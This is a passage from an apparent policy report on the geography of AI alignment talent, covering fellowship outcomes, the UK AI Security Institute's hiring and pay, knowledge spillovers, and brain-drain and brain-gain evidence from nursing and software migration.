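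### Where trainees come from and where they go

Nobody seems to have published a census of alignment researchers by nationality and workplace. Without one, it is impossible to know how migration produced this distribution, including what share of alignment researchers from India or Britain stayed in their home countries and how many of those in Berkeley grew up abroad.

Training programmes might fill the gap, since they select people at the start of their careers and often keep in touch with them. MATS, the best documented of these, ran a 12-week programme in summer 2026. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing and travel. Fellows worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor's preference. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications for roughly 120 places, about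 two and a half times as many applications as three cohorts earlier.

That analysis breaks applicants down by education and student status, and MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) covers gender and race. These categories don't show how many fellows crossed a border to take part.

Information on what fellows do afterwards is better, but it covers the kind of work and not the place. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. An earlier survey, reported in MATS (2024), received answers from 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of these 72, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked in alignment, the share for all alumni would be about 36% instead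 of 78%. That is unlikely, but people who had left the field were probably less inclined to reply.

The independent researchers are especially hard to locate, because they can live anywhere and a count of organisations leaves out nearly all of them. A few alumni mentioned where they were. One had started graduate school at Oxford, and another had gone back to a doctorate at Imperial College London. These two cases show that some fellows go to Britain or return there, but not how many.

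In a later survey of 123 respondents, MATS (2026) reports that between 50% and more than 80% worked at safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but a table in the same analysis shows 83% to 100%. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part.

If 80% of the 446 people who had been through MATS by early 2026 worked in safety, that would be about 357 people, or a third of the 1,100 technical and non-technical workers in the field growth analysis. The analysis probably misses many people, although it is possible that one programme trained a third of the field.

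Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers more programmes. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, which he estimates is a third to a half of all their alumni, and judged whether each now worked in AI safety. LinkedIn profiles usually list universities and current location, so somebody could use the same profiles to build a rough version of the missing census, using first degrees as a proxy for origins, as the NeurIPS studies do. It would leave out people who don't use LinkedIn or don't mention their fellowship there.

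Even a complete record of careers would not show what difference the programmes made. Clay also asked what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 post, found no sign that anyone had tried to answer this. The programmes' effect on where fellows live is also uncertain. A fellow from Warsaw who stays in Berkeley after the programme might otherwise have moved there for a doctorate, or might have stayed in Poland and started a research group. Programmes like MATS have many more applicants than places, so comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off (a regression discontinuity design) could help show how much the programmes change where people live and work.

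## Why specialists gather near a few laboratories

Most of the largest teams that work openly on AI safety are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, close to frontier laboratories. People go there to learn from experienced colleagues, to study unreleased models with plenty of computing power, and to have a choice of employers. Funders, visas and pay also affect where they work. Some of these factors keep people in a particular city, but others only keep them with an employer, which could open an office elsewhere.

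### Learning from colleagues

Much of what an experienced evaluation team knows is tacit, so new members learn it by working there, and a year later they can teach the next newcomers. If people pass this knowledge on mainly in person, each arrival makes the team more attractive to other specialists, and losing several people at once could undo that advantage.

Teams can weaken the pull toward a few laboratories by putting their know-how into tools that outsiders can download. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with Inspect, its free evaluation software. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes now use it. Inspect saves a new team a lot of engineering, but the team still has to judge whether a surprising score means anything.

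Nobody seems to have measured how far alignment know-how travels, so the best evidence comes from inventors. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations record who knew about whose work. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) used these citations to test whether knowledge stays local. Inventors in one industry often live in the same city, so car engineers in Detroit would often cite each other even if they learned everything from journals. To account for this, they paired each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that didn't cite the same earlier invention.

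Citing patents were two to six times as likely as control patents to come from the original inventor's metropolitan area, even after companies' citations of their own patents were excluded. The industry's location does not fully explain this difference, since it would make both groups equally likely to come from that area. The effect faded over time, "but only very slowly", and most citations still came from other places.

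In 2005, Thompson and Fox-Kean argued that the technology classes behind this result were too broad, so a patent and its control could concern quite different inventions. When they matched patents more narrowly, the local effect within the United States disappeared. The original team disputed this in a published reply, and the size of the effect is still uncertain.

A citation doesn't show that anybody became better at their job, either. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tested this more directly with records of 109,846 inventors. The ten largest clusters in computer science contain 69% of all American inventors in that field. Moretti compared the same inventor's output in different places, so the fact that talented people tend to choose large clusters doesn't by itself produce the result. The relationship was roughly:

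patents per year ∝ (cluster size)^0.07

Moving to a cluster twice as large raises an inventor's output by about 5%, and moving to one ten times as large raises it by about 17%. These gains are useful but too small to explain why nearly everyone would want to live in the same place.

People might also move when their careers are already taking off, which would make the new city look more helpful than it was. To address this, Moretti studied the decline of Kodak, the photography company that dominated Rochester, New York. As Kodak shrank, so did the local cluster. Inventors working outside photography at other Rochester companies became about a fifth less productive compared with inventors elsewhere. They had not moved or changed field, so the timing of their careers can't easily explain the loss, although the city's decline could have hurt them in other ways.

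### When Germany dismissed its scientists

The best evidence against local spillovers comes from the Nazi purge of German universities. A law passed in April 1933 expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years the universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining staff were.

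*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) followed the scientists in these subjects at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Professors in the depleted departments did not publish less than those elsewhere, which suggests that they had not learned a lot from their local colleagues. The published version (Waldinger, 2012) adds that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of colleagues at the same university.

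By contrast, a physicist who lost a co-author of average quality published about 13% less, and a chemist 16.5% less. A co-author's dismissal reduced output only if the two had written together in the previous four years. Many of these pairs worked at different universities and kept in touch by letter.

Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty was very important for how doctoral students fared, but not for how professors did. Its proposed explanation is that young researchers don't yet belong to a professional network outside their own university.

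Evidence from the United States, which received many of the dismissed scientists, fits this pattern. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared the research fields of chemists who emigrated there with those of other German chemists. American inventors' patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from new researchers entering those fields, while inventors who already worked in them did not become more productive.

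These findings are compatible with Moretti's because they concern different people. A German physics professor in 1930 published his results and could discuss them by post with anyone in Europe. Inventors mostly work for companies, which keep inventions secret until they file a patent, so being nearby may be the only way to hear about them. A large cluster can also raise an inventor's output in ways that don't depend on learning from neighbours, such as by giving her specialised suppliers and a job that suits her better. Jaffe's team measured where knowledge went, and it could stay mostly local without making established scientists much more productive.

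Alignment researchers differ in how much they benefit from working near colleagues. A theorist who publishes everything and meets her co-authors online probably loses little by living in Lisbon. Someone who has never run an evaluation, or who studies a model that outsiders can't use, can gain much more from working beside experienced people. If the German results carry over to alignment, a senior researcher's departure from a country would harm the students she would have supervised more than her established colleagues.

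### Access to models

Access to unreleased models attracts researchers because they can't study those models anywhere else. Public bodies also use this access to recruit. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from August 2026, promises "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute". Access can also lead to more access, because a team that finds serious flaws gives companies a reason to share the next model, which helps the team recruit. If a testing body loses access, it loses one of its main attractions for staff.

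Access to a company's models depends more on a researcher's employer than on their city. An employee at Google DeepMind's London office can work on the company's models without moving to California. A researcher who lives near a San Francisco laboratory but does not work there has no more access than one in Nairobi. Companies could spread this part of alignment capacity by opening offices elsewhere, though they would decide who works there and what the staff may publish.

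Open-weight models reduce the attraction of working at these laboratories. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. As the gap narrows, researchers outside the laboratories can study systems closer to the frontier.

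### Employers, funders and visas

Many alignment jobs are insecure because small non-profits and independent researchers often depend on short grants. An evaluator in Berkeley whose grant runs out can apply to several organisations without moving house. In a city with only one alignment employer, she may have to move abroad or leave the field. Her presence in Berkeley also makes the city a better place to start a new organisation, because founders can hire people like her there.

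AI companies in general have drawn people to California in this way for years. An older map by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, put 27% of American AI workers in San Francisco. The city took 26% of its AI talent from universities in the eastern United States, while New York, Boston and Washington took only about 5% of theirs from the West Coast. But San Francisco's AI workforce was growing by 18%, compared with 30% to 57% in the East Coast hubs.

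Personal contacts steer people towards places where their colleagues have already gone. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) examines Jewish academics whom the Nazi government had dismissed. Those who knew more of the people who emigrated in 1933 and 1934 were more likely to escape themselves, and early émigrés helped others reach the places where they had settled. The study used differences in dismissal dates to separate the effect of these contacts from other reasons for leaving. Refugees needed help far more than a machine-learning graduate with a job offer does, so the effect is probably smaller today. Still, a former colleague in Berkeley can recommend someone for a job or warn her which teams to avoid.

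Funders strengthen a cluster when they pay for training and research there, but they can also counteract clustering by supporting people where they already live. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement reports that its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 each. That could fund a small university group for a few years. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri are wary of the institute becoming a research funder, because assessing and supervising grants could overstretch its technical staff.

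Visas determine which of the researchers drawn to these laboratories can move there. Once an employer has sponsored one foreign researcher, sponsoring another is easier because the lawyers and paperwork are already in place. Governments can interrupt this hiring at any time by restricting visas.

### Pay and the move into companies

Frontier laboratories can offer shares as well as salaries, which makes their pay hard for other employers to match. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was an early backer of Anthropic but sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after joining the AI Security Institute, which he chairs. He called the choice "expensive". The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a $100,000 stake would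 have grown to $22.5 million, before dilution from new shares.

Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times the institute's maximum. High pay at these companies may draw more people into AI in the long run, but it makes experienced people harder for a public body to recruit.

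Universities have long been losing AI specialists to industry. Stanford HAI's 2024 *AI Index* shows that 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, about the same share as went into academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. There seems to be no comparable current count of professors who leave. Many professors also keep a university post while working for a company, so it isn't always clear who has left.

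In an older study, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin looked at AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Like the German doctoral students, they appear to have suffered from losing teachers. Start-ups are a poor measure of alignment research, but a student who wants to learn how to test models also needs a supervisor.

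Universities now build hardly any notable models. A professor who wants to study how training creates unwanted behaviour in the largest models may therefore have to join a company that trains them, even if her university matches the company's salary.

The leading laboratories also attract people who run public research. Matt Clifford, who chaired Britain's research funding agency ARIA, took a job at Anthropic in 2026 and then gave up the ARIA post in September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards meant to let Clifford do both jobs lasted five days, and that members of Parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict of interest.

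Some people leave the companies because they object to what the companies are doing. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already had high-profile resignations over safety. People who resign for this reason might be good recruits for public testing bodies, but a few well-known cases don't show that many people do so, or that those who do end up in government.

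### How Britain's AI Security Institute recruits

The British institute could hire quickly because the civil service let it depart from the normal rules, which require open competition for jobs. Open competition takes time. AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates government hiring, began working with the institute on the problem in 2024.

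Their solution was a "class approval". Normally, a department must ask the commission about each senior person it wants to hire without open competition. With a class approval, the commission agrees in advance to a type of job and a set of conditions, and the department can then fill several posts without asking again. The institute's conditions include technical and behavioural interviews. It must also report the appointments, and the commission publishes the senior ones.

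The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at the institute between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, as well as research and software engineers, who are listed because of either their grade or their salary. Each appointment lasts 24 months, so the earliest will end in about spring 2027. Unless the institute finds another way to keep these people, the method that sped up hiring may also create a retention problem.

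The institute pays its specialists a normal civil service salary plus a technical allowance. The August 2026 advertisement gives these figures:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
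| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly half of the total. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 and brings the package to nearly £167,000. The maximum salary has not risen since at least April 2025, when an advertisement copied on the job site Jobijoba offered £145,000, with a lower base and a higher allowance than now. Inflation has therefore reduced the real value of the top salary, while companies' offers have remained far above it.

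There is little room to raise pay within the civil service. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the institute's parent department offered up to £174,000 for the director general who oversees all its work on AI and emerging technology. An engineer paid even a tenth of a multimillion-dollar package could earn more than that director general.

Most public bodies can't match even the institute's pay. In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advertised for a specialist in AI and physical systems at £45,841 (MI5, MI6 & GCHQ, *NCSC Cyber Physical AI Researcher*, 2026). That is close to the institute's level 4 salary without the allowance, and less than a third of the institute's maximum.

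The AI Security Institute instead offers purpose and unusual responsibility. On its website, its chief scientist cited important work that the institute was "uniquely able to execute on" when explaining why he had joined. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of its red teams (groups that attack a model to find weaknesses), chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Some staff described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to leave eventually.

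Security clearance is harder for foreign recruits to get. The institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, but the job it advertised in April 2025 required a level of clearance that calls for at least two years of residence in Britain. A specialist who arrived from abroad on a 24-month appointment would meet that requirement just as the appointment ended. Not every job needs this clearance. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said that clearance processes can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. He also criticised rigid promotion structures and said that name-blind recruitment can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

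### Whether hiring limits the institute

The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* counted 23 new researchers in its early months, and by June 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It still gave the figure as "over 100" in October, so it is unclear whether it grew further in between. Its leadership page shows that Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, had led a team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

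It doesn't appear to publish how many people leave or where they go, so outsiders can't calculate its turnover or its losses to laboratories. Wallich now works for Constellation, an American non-profit, and mentors safety researchers in both countries. Neither Wallich nor Herbie Bradley, the start-up founder, went to a frontier laboratory, but two people whose moves attracted attention are not a useful sample of more than 100.

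Turnover at the top of the AI Security Institute is easier to see. By August 2025, its former director had moved to run AI policy in the parent department. An interim director was in charge in May 2026, and in November de Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The institute advertised for a chief research officer in June and was seeking expressions of interest for research director in October.

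Frequent changes of leadership could harm recruitment, because researchers often choose a job for the person who will direct their work. The number of ordinary vacancies looks manageable, though. The AI Security Institute's job page listed eight openings in October, four of which were general invitations to express interest. The short list might mean that the institute had filled most of its posts or that it lacked the money to create more.

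Judging by its results, a lack of skill doesn't seem to be holding the institute back. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and Davies's team broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite lower pay. More hiring could not have prevented the 17-day interruption to its model access that autumn.

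Staff numbers probably limit how much the institute can do at once. Its researchers cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, alignment and the control of AI agents, while companies release new models every few months. Wallich said that tests tend to lag behind the use of models and that public bodies' staff numbers grow more slowly than private AI research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against giving them too many jobs. Hiring therefore seems to affect the range of the institute's work and the stability of its leadership more than the quality of its individual tests.

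Rules about what officials may do after leaving government could affect hiring too. Ministers asked the Civil Service Commission to review them, and it published its recommendations in November 2026. Strict limits would make it harder for former officials to take confidential knowledge about one company's model to a competitor. They might also discourage specialists who expect to return to a laboratory from joining government for two years.

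The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is closer to most of the laboratories but has much less money. The New York Times puts its 2026 funding at about $10 million, compared with £360 million (about $480 million) for the British institute. The British sum probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks. At the British institute's top salary, $10 million would pay for about 50 specialists and leave nothing for computing, pensions or offices. A centre of that size could easily have become the bottleneck when the White House wanted American reviews to come before British ones.

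## How the chance to emigrate affects skills at home

Most people who would like a well-paid job abroad never get one, but hoping for one can influence what they study. A little algebra shows when this leads to a brain gain.

### The model

Suppose trained people have a chance p of emigrating, and a share e(p) of each generation trains when the chance is p. A share 1 − p of those who train stay, so the number of specialists at home is proportional to:

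(1 − p) × e(p)

A higher p reduces the first factor and, if people want to go abroad, increases the second. Higher pay abroad can be a strong attraction. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) reports that in the early 2000s a nurse in the United States earned about 13 times as much as a college-educated worker in the Philippines. If nursing paid 1 unit at home and 13 in the United States, a 10% chance of leaving would raise a student's expected pay from 1 to 2.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13).

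The derivative of the number at home with respect to p is proportional to (1 − p)e′(p) − e(p), which is positive when:

p × e′(p) / e(p) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the elasticity of training, the percentage by which training grows when the chance of leaving grows by 1%. It has to exceed the threshold on the right side.

If p is 10%, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A 1% increase in the chance of leaving, from 10% to 10.1%, lowers the share who stay from 90% to 89.9%, and 0.11% more training makes up for that. If p is 50%, the threshold is 1, so the number of specialists at home rises only if training grows by a larger percentage than the chance of leaving. A little emigration can therefore increase that number even when a lot would reduce it. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, for example, the number grows until a third of those who train leave, and shrinks after that.

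The model assumes that anyone who wants to train can do so, that all trained people are equally likely to leave, and that those who stay find work in their field. Any of these assumptions could be wrong for alignment.

### Filipino nurses

In 2000 the United States released unused work visas and loosened its limit on how many could go to people from one country. The number of Filipino nurses moving there rose from 1,207 in 1999 to 7,323 in 2006. Enrolment in nursing degrees in the Philippines also rose, from 90,000 in 2000 to over 400,000 in 2006, although a former health secretary had warned in 2003 that the country would soon be "bled dry of nurses".

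Batista and colleagues report that 26,835 nurses left for the United States between 2000 and 2006, while 113,775 obtained a Philippine nursing licence, or 4.2 new licences for each departure. Yet they also state in the same review that nine nurses obtained licences for each additional one who moved abroad.

The higher ratio comes from Abarcar and Theoharides, who were trying to isolate the effect of the visas. Some of the 113,775 would have become nurses without the new visas, and some of the 26,835 would have emigrated anyway. To remove these people from the calculation, the study split 74 provinces into two groups by how many nurses they had sent to the United States in 1990. Migrants help friends and former classmates to follow them, so the new visas mattered more in provinces that already had nurses there. Compared with the low-migration provinces, the average high-migration province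 gained 293.6 extra licensed nurses a year and sent 32 extra nurses to the United States:

293.6 / 32 ≈ 9.2

The two ratios also cover different years. A nursing degree takes four years, so the count for 2000 to 2006 includes the departures during the boom but misses many of the students whom the boom attracted. Nursing graduates did not peak until 2009, when there were 113,484, about ten times as many as in 2002. The provincial estimate includes licences from these later years and is the better measure of what the visas caused. The ratio of 4.2 only describes what happened from 2000 to 2006. Both ratios are above the break-even point of one new licence per emigrant, so the country gained by either measure.

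The end of the boom makes the result more convincing. The extra visas ran out unexpectedly in February 2007, and the high-migration provinces gradually lost their lead in nursing enrolment. An unrelated trend could explain both the rise and the decline only if it had reversed at about the same time.

But some of the new nurses were not as good as earlier ones, and some did not find paid nursing jobs. Among the additional people who took the licensing exam because of the boom, 38% passed, compared with 58% of candidates before it. Abarcar and Theoharides could not tell whether the pass rate was lower because the new courses were worse or because the students were weaker. The record class of 2009 graduated when only about 2,000 Filipino nurses a year were getting American visas, fewer than one for every 50 graduates. Many found nursing work at home, and a government scheme hired 20,000. Others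 paid hospitals to let them work as volunteers or took jobs in call centres.

Most of the new nursing students in the Philippines had switched from other degrees. Total college enrolment hardly changed, although more students graduated. The country therefore gained nurses partly by losing people who would have entered other occupations.

### Indian software workers

Indians who wanted to work in American software companies mostly needed an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. The US Congress, which caps the number of these visas, raised the cap substantially around 2000 and lowered it in 2004, for reasons that had little to do with Indian students. Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, studied how people in India responded to these changes. When the cap rose, enrolment grew more in college departments that already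 had many former students in the United States. Employment in the affected occupations also grew more in regions with strong American connections, mainly among younger workers.

Batista and colleagues summarise the result as a 5.8% rise in Indian IT employment for every 10% rise in the earnings of Indian migrants in the United States. These are the combined earnings of all Indian migrants in an occupation, so they rise when more people migrate as well as when American salaries rise. Khanna and Morales's estimates for workers of all ages range from 5.3% to 8.9%, depending on the method.

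These figures count only people working in India, so they already exclude emigrants. Any positive number means the response exceeded the model's threshold. That threshold may have been fairly high, because around 2000 the American IT sector had one Indian-born worker for every two IT workers in India. If a third of trained people leave, the threshold is 0.5.

Khanna and Morales also built a model of the Indian and American economies, because comparing regions can't give the effect on India as a whole. They compared actual migration between 1995 and 2010 with a simulation in which only half as many Indians could emigrate. The table gives the effect of the higher level of migration on India in 2010, under different assumptions.

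| Assumption | Computer scientists in India | Indian IT output | Living standards in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| People consider the chance of emigrating when they choose a career | +42% | +25% | +0.07% |
| People ignore that chance | −10% | −10% | −0.05% |
| People consider it, but emigrants never return | +19% | +12% | +0.04% |

In Khanna and Morales's model, emigration would reduce the number of computer scientists in India by 10% if the chance to leave did not affect career choices. When career choices do respond, the number rises by 42%. But the effect on living standards is tiny, and it depends on the additional computer scientists improving Indian technology. When Khanna and Morales removed that benefit from the model, IT output still rose by 15%, but living standards fell by 0.06% because too many people had trained for American jobs they didn't get.

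The simulation also assumes that the most able computer scientists are the most likely to leave, so people who enter the field because of the visas and then stay are less skilled on average. A workforce that is 42% larger therefore has less than 42% more skill in total.

### Losses in Europe

Emigration from eastern Europe after the EU expanded hurt companies there, at least for a while. Older member states opened their labour markets to the new members at different times and for different industries. Giesing and Laurentsyeva used these differences in *Firms Left Behind* to compare companies in ten eastern European countries between 2004 and 2014. As university-educated workers left, labour costs rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, according to Batista and colleagues. The losses faded as companies adjusted.

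Giesing and Laurentsyeva suggest that companies lost workers who knew how their business operated. New graduates can't replace this knowledge immediately, even if the country has as many graduates as before. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence from the Philippines, which concerns the number of qualified people and not how well their employers perform. An evaluation team that loses an experienced member would probably suffer in the same way, and AI models could change a great deal before the team recovered.

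In Italy, a large rise in the emigration of young, skilled people reduced the number of new firms by 4.8%. Some of the emigrants would have started companies, a loss that a count of graduates would not show. Italy was in the aftermath of a recession, and Batista and colleagues think that people who leave in such conditions are less likely to invest at home later. In alignment, the equivalent would be losing the person who would have set up a country's first testing organisation.

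Brain gain also seems to depend on a country's income and size. *The brain drain from developing countries* reports that the chance to emigrate encourages education in low- and lower-middle-income countries, but the effect weakens or disappears in richer ones. In many small island states, more than 70% of highly educated people emigrate. If a new graduate had a 70% chance of emigrating, the threshold would be 2.3, which few countries could exceed. The overview estimates that emigration lowers incomes by more than 2% in six small countries, including Barbados and Mauritius.

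### What a gain requires

Three conditions stand out in this evidence:

- Training has to expand when more people want it. In the Philippines, existing private colleges added nursing courses. Provinces where a larger share of private colleges already taught nursing had less room to do this, and enrolment there barely rose.
- Emigration has to be attractive but uncertain, so that many people train and only some of them leave.
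- Those who stay need jobs that use what they learned. Batista and colleagues give the example of English, which is useful at home even if the visa never comes.

These conditions don't fully predict when skilled emigration produces a gain. *International Migration*, a 2026 review by Yang, Batista and colleagues, still lists that question for future research. Abarcar and Theoharides doubt that colleges in sub-Saharan Africa could expand as the Philippine ones did. Yet a study of 53 African countries, which Batista and colleagues cite, found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home.

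Nobody seems to have measured whether jobs at foreign AI laboratories lead more people to train in alignment at home. Everything below about alignment is therefore inference from other professions.

### Whether alignment training can expand

Specialised alignment programmes have few places. MATS had about 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026. If the number of places is fixed, greater interest raises the number of applicants but not the number trained. The elasticity of training is then zero, so any increase in emigration reduces the number of specialists at home.

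Adding training places requires supervisors, and alignment differs most from nursing in how few it has. A Filipino college could recruit teachers for a new nursing course from a large profession, but a country with four alignment researchers has almost no one to recruit, and if one of them leaves, it may train fewer people than before. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least one that year is 34%.

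Existing machine-learning degrees offer a way around the shortage. They already teach students to run experiments, write code and analyse results, so a computer science department could build a course on evaluation from them. Students could practise on open-weight models with free software such as Inspect. Students in neighbouring subjects could also move into alignment, as Filipino students moved into nursing, and probably in much less than four years. Such courses could teach people to run standard tests, but graduates would still need to pick up tacit knowledge on the job.

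The model also assumes that people train at home and then decide whether to leave. In alignment, people often go to Berkeley or London to train, so the best-known programmes can increase emigration before they increase skills at home. Rejected applicants may matter more for brain gain. MATS turned down roughly 2,000 people for that summer, and many of them had presumably studied the subject to apply. Like the Filipino nurses who never got a visa, most probably stayed where they were. It is not known how much they learned or whether they kept studying it.

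### Selection instead of a lottery

AI laboratories hire the people they think are best. Suppose 100 people train in alignment in one country. Ten are outstanding and each have a 91% chance of getting a job abroad, while the other 90 each have a 1% chance. On average ten people leave, so p is 10% and the threshold is 0.11, which looks easy to meet. But about nine of the ten who leave are outstanding, so the country keeps only about one of its ten best people. Even if training grew enough to replace everyone who left, the replacements would mostly be weaker. For work that depends on a few very good researchers, this could be a loss even if the total number of researchers rose.

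Strict selection can weaken the incentive too. If the 90 know that their chance is 1%, the prospect of a foreign job gives them little reason to train. The incentive is strongest for people who don't yet know how good they are. Many newcomers to alignment may be in that position, since the field is young and few universities teach it. Even the strongest candidates face some uncertainty, because a visa refusal can keep someone with a job offer at home.

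The reward is large enough to attract people. Some laboratories offer packages about ten times the highest ordinary salary at Britain's AI Security Institute, a gap close to the one facing Filipino nurses. Brain gain tends to be weaker in rich countries because their graduates have less to gain from moving, but in AI a British or Canadian student could have almost as strong a reason to train as an Indian one.

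Restricting emigration could therefore eventually reduce the number of skilled people at home. Fewer AI researchers are now moving to the United States, which keeps some trained people in their own countries. But if students conclude that American jobs are out of reach, fewer may train, as happened with nursing in the Philippines after 2007. In India, by contrast, engineering's share of enrolment dipped after the 2004 visa cut in the regions most connected to the United States but then held fairly steady, because India by then had a large software industry of its own.

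### Work for those who stay

Few countries have an alignment industry that could play this role. Most organisations that openly hire for this work are American or British, so someone who trains in Manila and gets no foreign offer will probably take an ordinary machine-learning job. Alignment is a safer choice than nursing was because the skills are useful to many employers, so more people may be willing to try it.

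The country then gains a machine-learning engineer, but she may not work as an evaluator. She adds to its alignment capacity only if somebody later pays her to test models or study how they go wrong. Until then she is only potential capacity, and her knowledge of evaluation may soon be out of date because the field changes so quickly.

India could plausibly see a real gain, since it has many machine-learning students and a large technology industry that can employ them. That industry first grew by selling abroad, and software rose from 2% of Indian exports in 1995 to 26% around the turn of the century. Indian companies might sell model testing to foreign laboratories in the same way, provided the laboratories gave them access. A small country with one research group has much less chance of a gain, because it can't easily train replacements and a domestic market for evaluation is unlikely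 to appear without public money. But it would need far fewer posts than the 20,000 that the Philippine government created for nurses, since Britain's whole institute has little more than 100 technical staff.

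## How emigrants and returnees pass knowledge back

An evaluator who moves from Nairobi to London may still help Kenya test AI systems if some of what she learns in London gets back. She could advise former classmates by email, move home after a few years, or persuade her employer to open an office or start a project in Nairobi. Economists have studied all three routes, mostly by tracking patents and scientific papers.

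### Keeping in touch from abroad

The easiest way for emigrants to pass knowledge back is to talk to former colleagues at home, since nobody has to move again. For example, an emigrant hears about a new technique at work and tells a former colleague, who tries it. If the colleague gets stuck, the emigrant can explain what the published description leaves out.

Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, tested whether this happens on a scale that matters. American patents don't record where inventors were born, so Kerr inferred their ethnicity from their surnames, treating an Agrawal or a Banerjee as probably Indian and a Ming or a Yu as probably Chinese. The Cleveland Fed's *U.S. Ethnic Scientists and Entrepreneurs* (2007), Kerr's short account of the method, covers 4.3 million inventor names on patents granted between 1975 and 1999. In a check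 of its accuracy, the method labelled 99% of inventors who filed from Japan as Japanese. But it can't tell a recent immigrant from someone whose great-grandparents emigrated.

Kerr found that inventors abroad cited American inventors of their own ethnicity 50% more often than those of other ethnicities, as summarized in *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013). The difference was largest just after an invention appeared, when few people knew about it and fewer understood how to make it work. Kerr also found that when a country's scientific ties to the United States grew by 10%, its manufacturing output rose by 1% to 3%. (Batista and colleagues quote only the 3% figure.) A growing economy might produce both more emigrants and more output, so Kerr used changes in American immigration quotas, which the home countries did not control.

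These results show that diaspora ties help, but not that a country gains by having its inventors abroad, because those inventors might have helped more at home. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011) made that comparison for India in *Brain drain or brain bank?*. They identified the earlier patents cited by 793 patents from inventors living in India, and matched each cited patent with a control patent from the same year and narrow technology class.

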